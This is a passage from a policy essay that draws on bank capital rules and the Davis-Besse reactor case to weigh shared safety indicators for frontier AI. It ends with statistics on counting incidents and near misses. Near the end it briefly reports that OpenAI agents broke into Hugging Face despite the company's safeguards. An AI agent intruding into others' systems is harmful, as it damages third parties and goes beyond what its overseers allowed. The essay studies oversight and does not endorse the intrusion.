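In banking, comparison alone did not remove the differences. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor" for a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank that calculates this total with its own models must use at least 72.5 per cent of the total under a standard method. If its models give €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion.

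The output floor resembles the common floor proposed for AI, because a bank can keep its own model but cannot use it to go below an agreed minimum. This agreement came almost five years after the first comparison, and the Committee later extended the phase-in to 2028.

Direct inspection changed banks' behaviour sooner. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks, partly to reduce unjustified differences between them. The resulting corrections raised the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by about 12 per cent, or €275 billion. This is strong evidence that comparable measures can change what companies do, but the central bank had the legal power to demand the corrections.

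It is much harder to say whether the comparisons prevented bank failures. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital was above the required minimum when it failed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and depositors withdrew their money faster than it could raise cash, a danger the capital ratio did not reflect.

### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its current system of reactor oversight in April 2000. Operators report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC rates each one green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing safety concern. The indicators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were green in March 2002, when workers discovered that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining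 less than a centimetre thick still held back the pressure there.

One of the indicators measured coolant leakage, but it compared the leak rate with the limit in the plant's licence. The leak was too slow to approach that limit, but the acid caused damage over years. Staff had seen other signs, including air filters that kept clogging and rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but had not traced them to their cause. In September 2002 an NRC task force concluded that the operator, the industry and the NRC itself had failed to follow up adequately on experience at other plants.

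In 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in parts similar to those at Davis-Besse, and the NRC asked operators across the country about their own reactors. The NRC wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. The shared finding from Oconee prompted the inspection that revealed the danger, which the shared indicator had missed.

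The NRC kept its coloured indicators but relied on them less. One of its task force's 51 recommendations was to consider an indicator for leaks that operators had found but not repaired. In 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of vessel lids, and in 2006 it gave more weight to a plant's safety culture. The US Government Accountability Office reported that year that 79 of the country's 103 reactors had come under increased oversight at some point since 2001. Indicators and inspections together therefore affected where the regulator looked, even though the indicators had failed at Davis-Besse.

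The closest AI equivalent to the green leakage indicator would be a model that scored low on a shared test while staff saw worrying behaviour elsewhere. An oversight body would need to receive staff observations as well as test scores, and be able to investigate a model that had passed every test.

### What the older industries cannot tell AI developers

Banks and reactor operators can check their indicators against experience. A bank that forecasts its daily trading losses can compare about 250 forecasts a year with actual results. Under the Basel rules, a model stays in the green zone if losses exceed its forecast on four days or fewer, and enters the red zone at ten or more. AI developers have no such record of biological attacks carried out with a model's help, and it would be unacceptable to wait for attacks to provide one.

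There are also fewer cases to compare in AI than in nuclear power. Statisticians can look for patterns among 103 reactors that change slowly, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they replace those models every few months. If one company adopted a shared indicator and then had fewer incidents, the cause could just as well be a new model, a new security team or luck. A process as slow as the one that produced the output floor would also be too slow for AI, where models can saturate a test in about a year.

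Nobody has tested whether shared indicators reduce harm from frontier AI. The evidence that they change developers' behaviour is only indirect, and comes mainly from industries whose regulators can compel a response. Even a warning that leads to safeguards may not prevent an incident. OpenAI had treated models as High capability in cybersecurity since February 2026, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. That warning was the company's own, but a shared one could fail in the same way if the safeguards were inadequate. Bengio and colleagues found that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, partly because models and attacks change quickly.

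Counting severe AI incidents would not settle whether sharing indicators has improved oversight, because the indicators could work well without producing a clear drop in recorded incidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such incidents happen once every five years on average and shared indicators halve that rate. If incidents occur independently, observers would need 15 years without one to reject the old rate with 95 per cent confidence, because e^(−15/5) ≈ 0.05. Even at the lower rate, the chance of 15 years without an incident is only e^(−15/10), or about 22 per cent.

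Counting near misses would give an answer sooner because they are more common. If developers reported 40 serious near misses in one year and 20 in the next, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2 per cent of the time. Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 to improve estimates of harm, and the same reports could supply counts of near misses. Analysts would still have to rule out a drop in reporting as the cause, and compare developers that used the shared indicator with those that did not.
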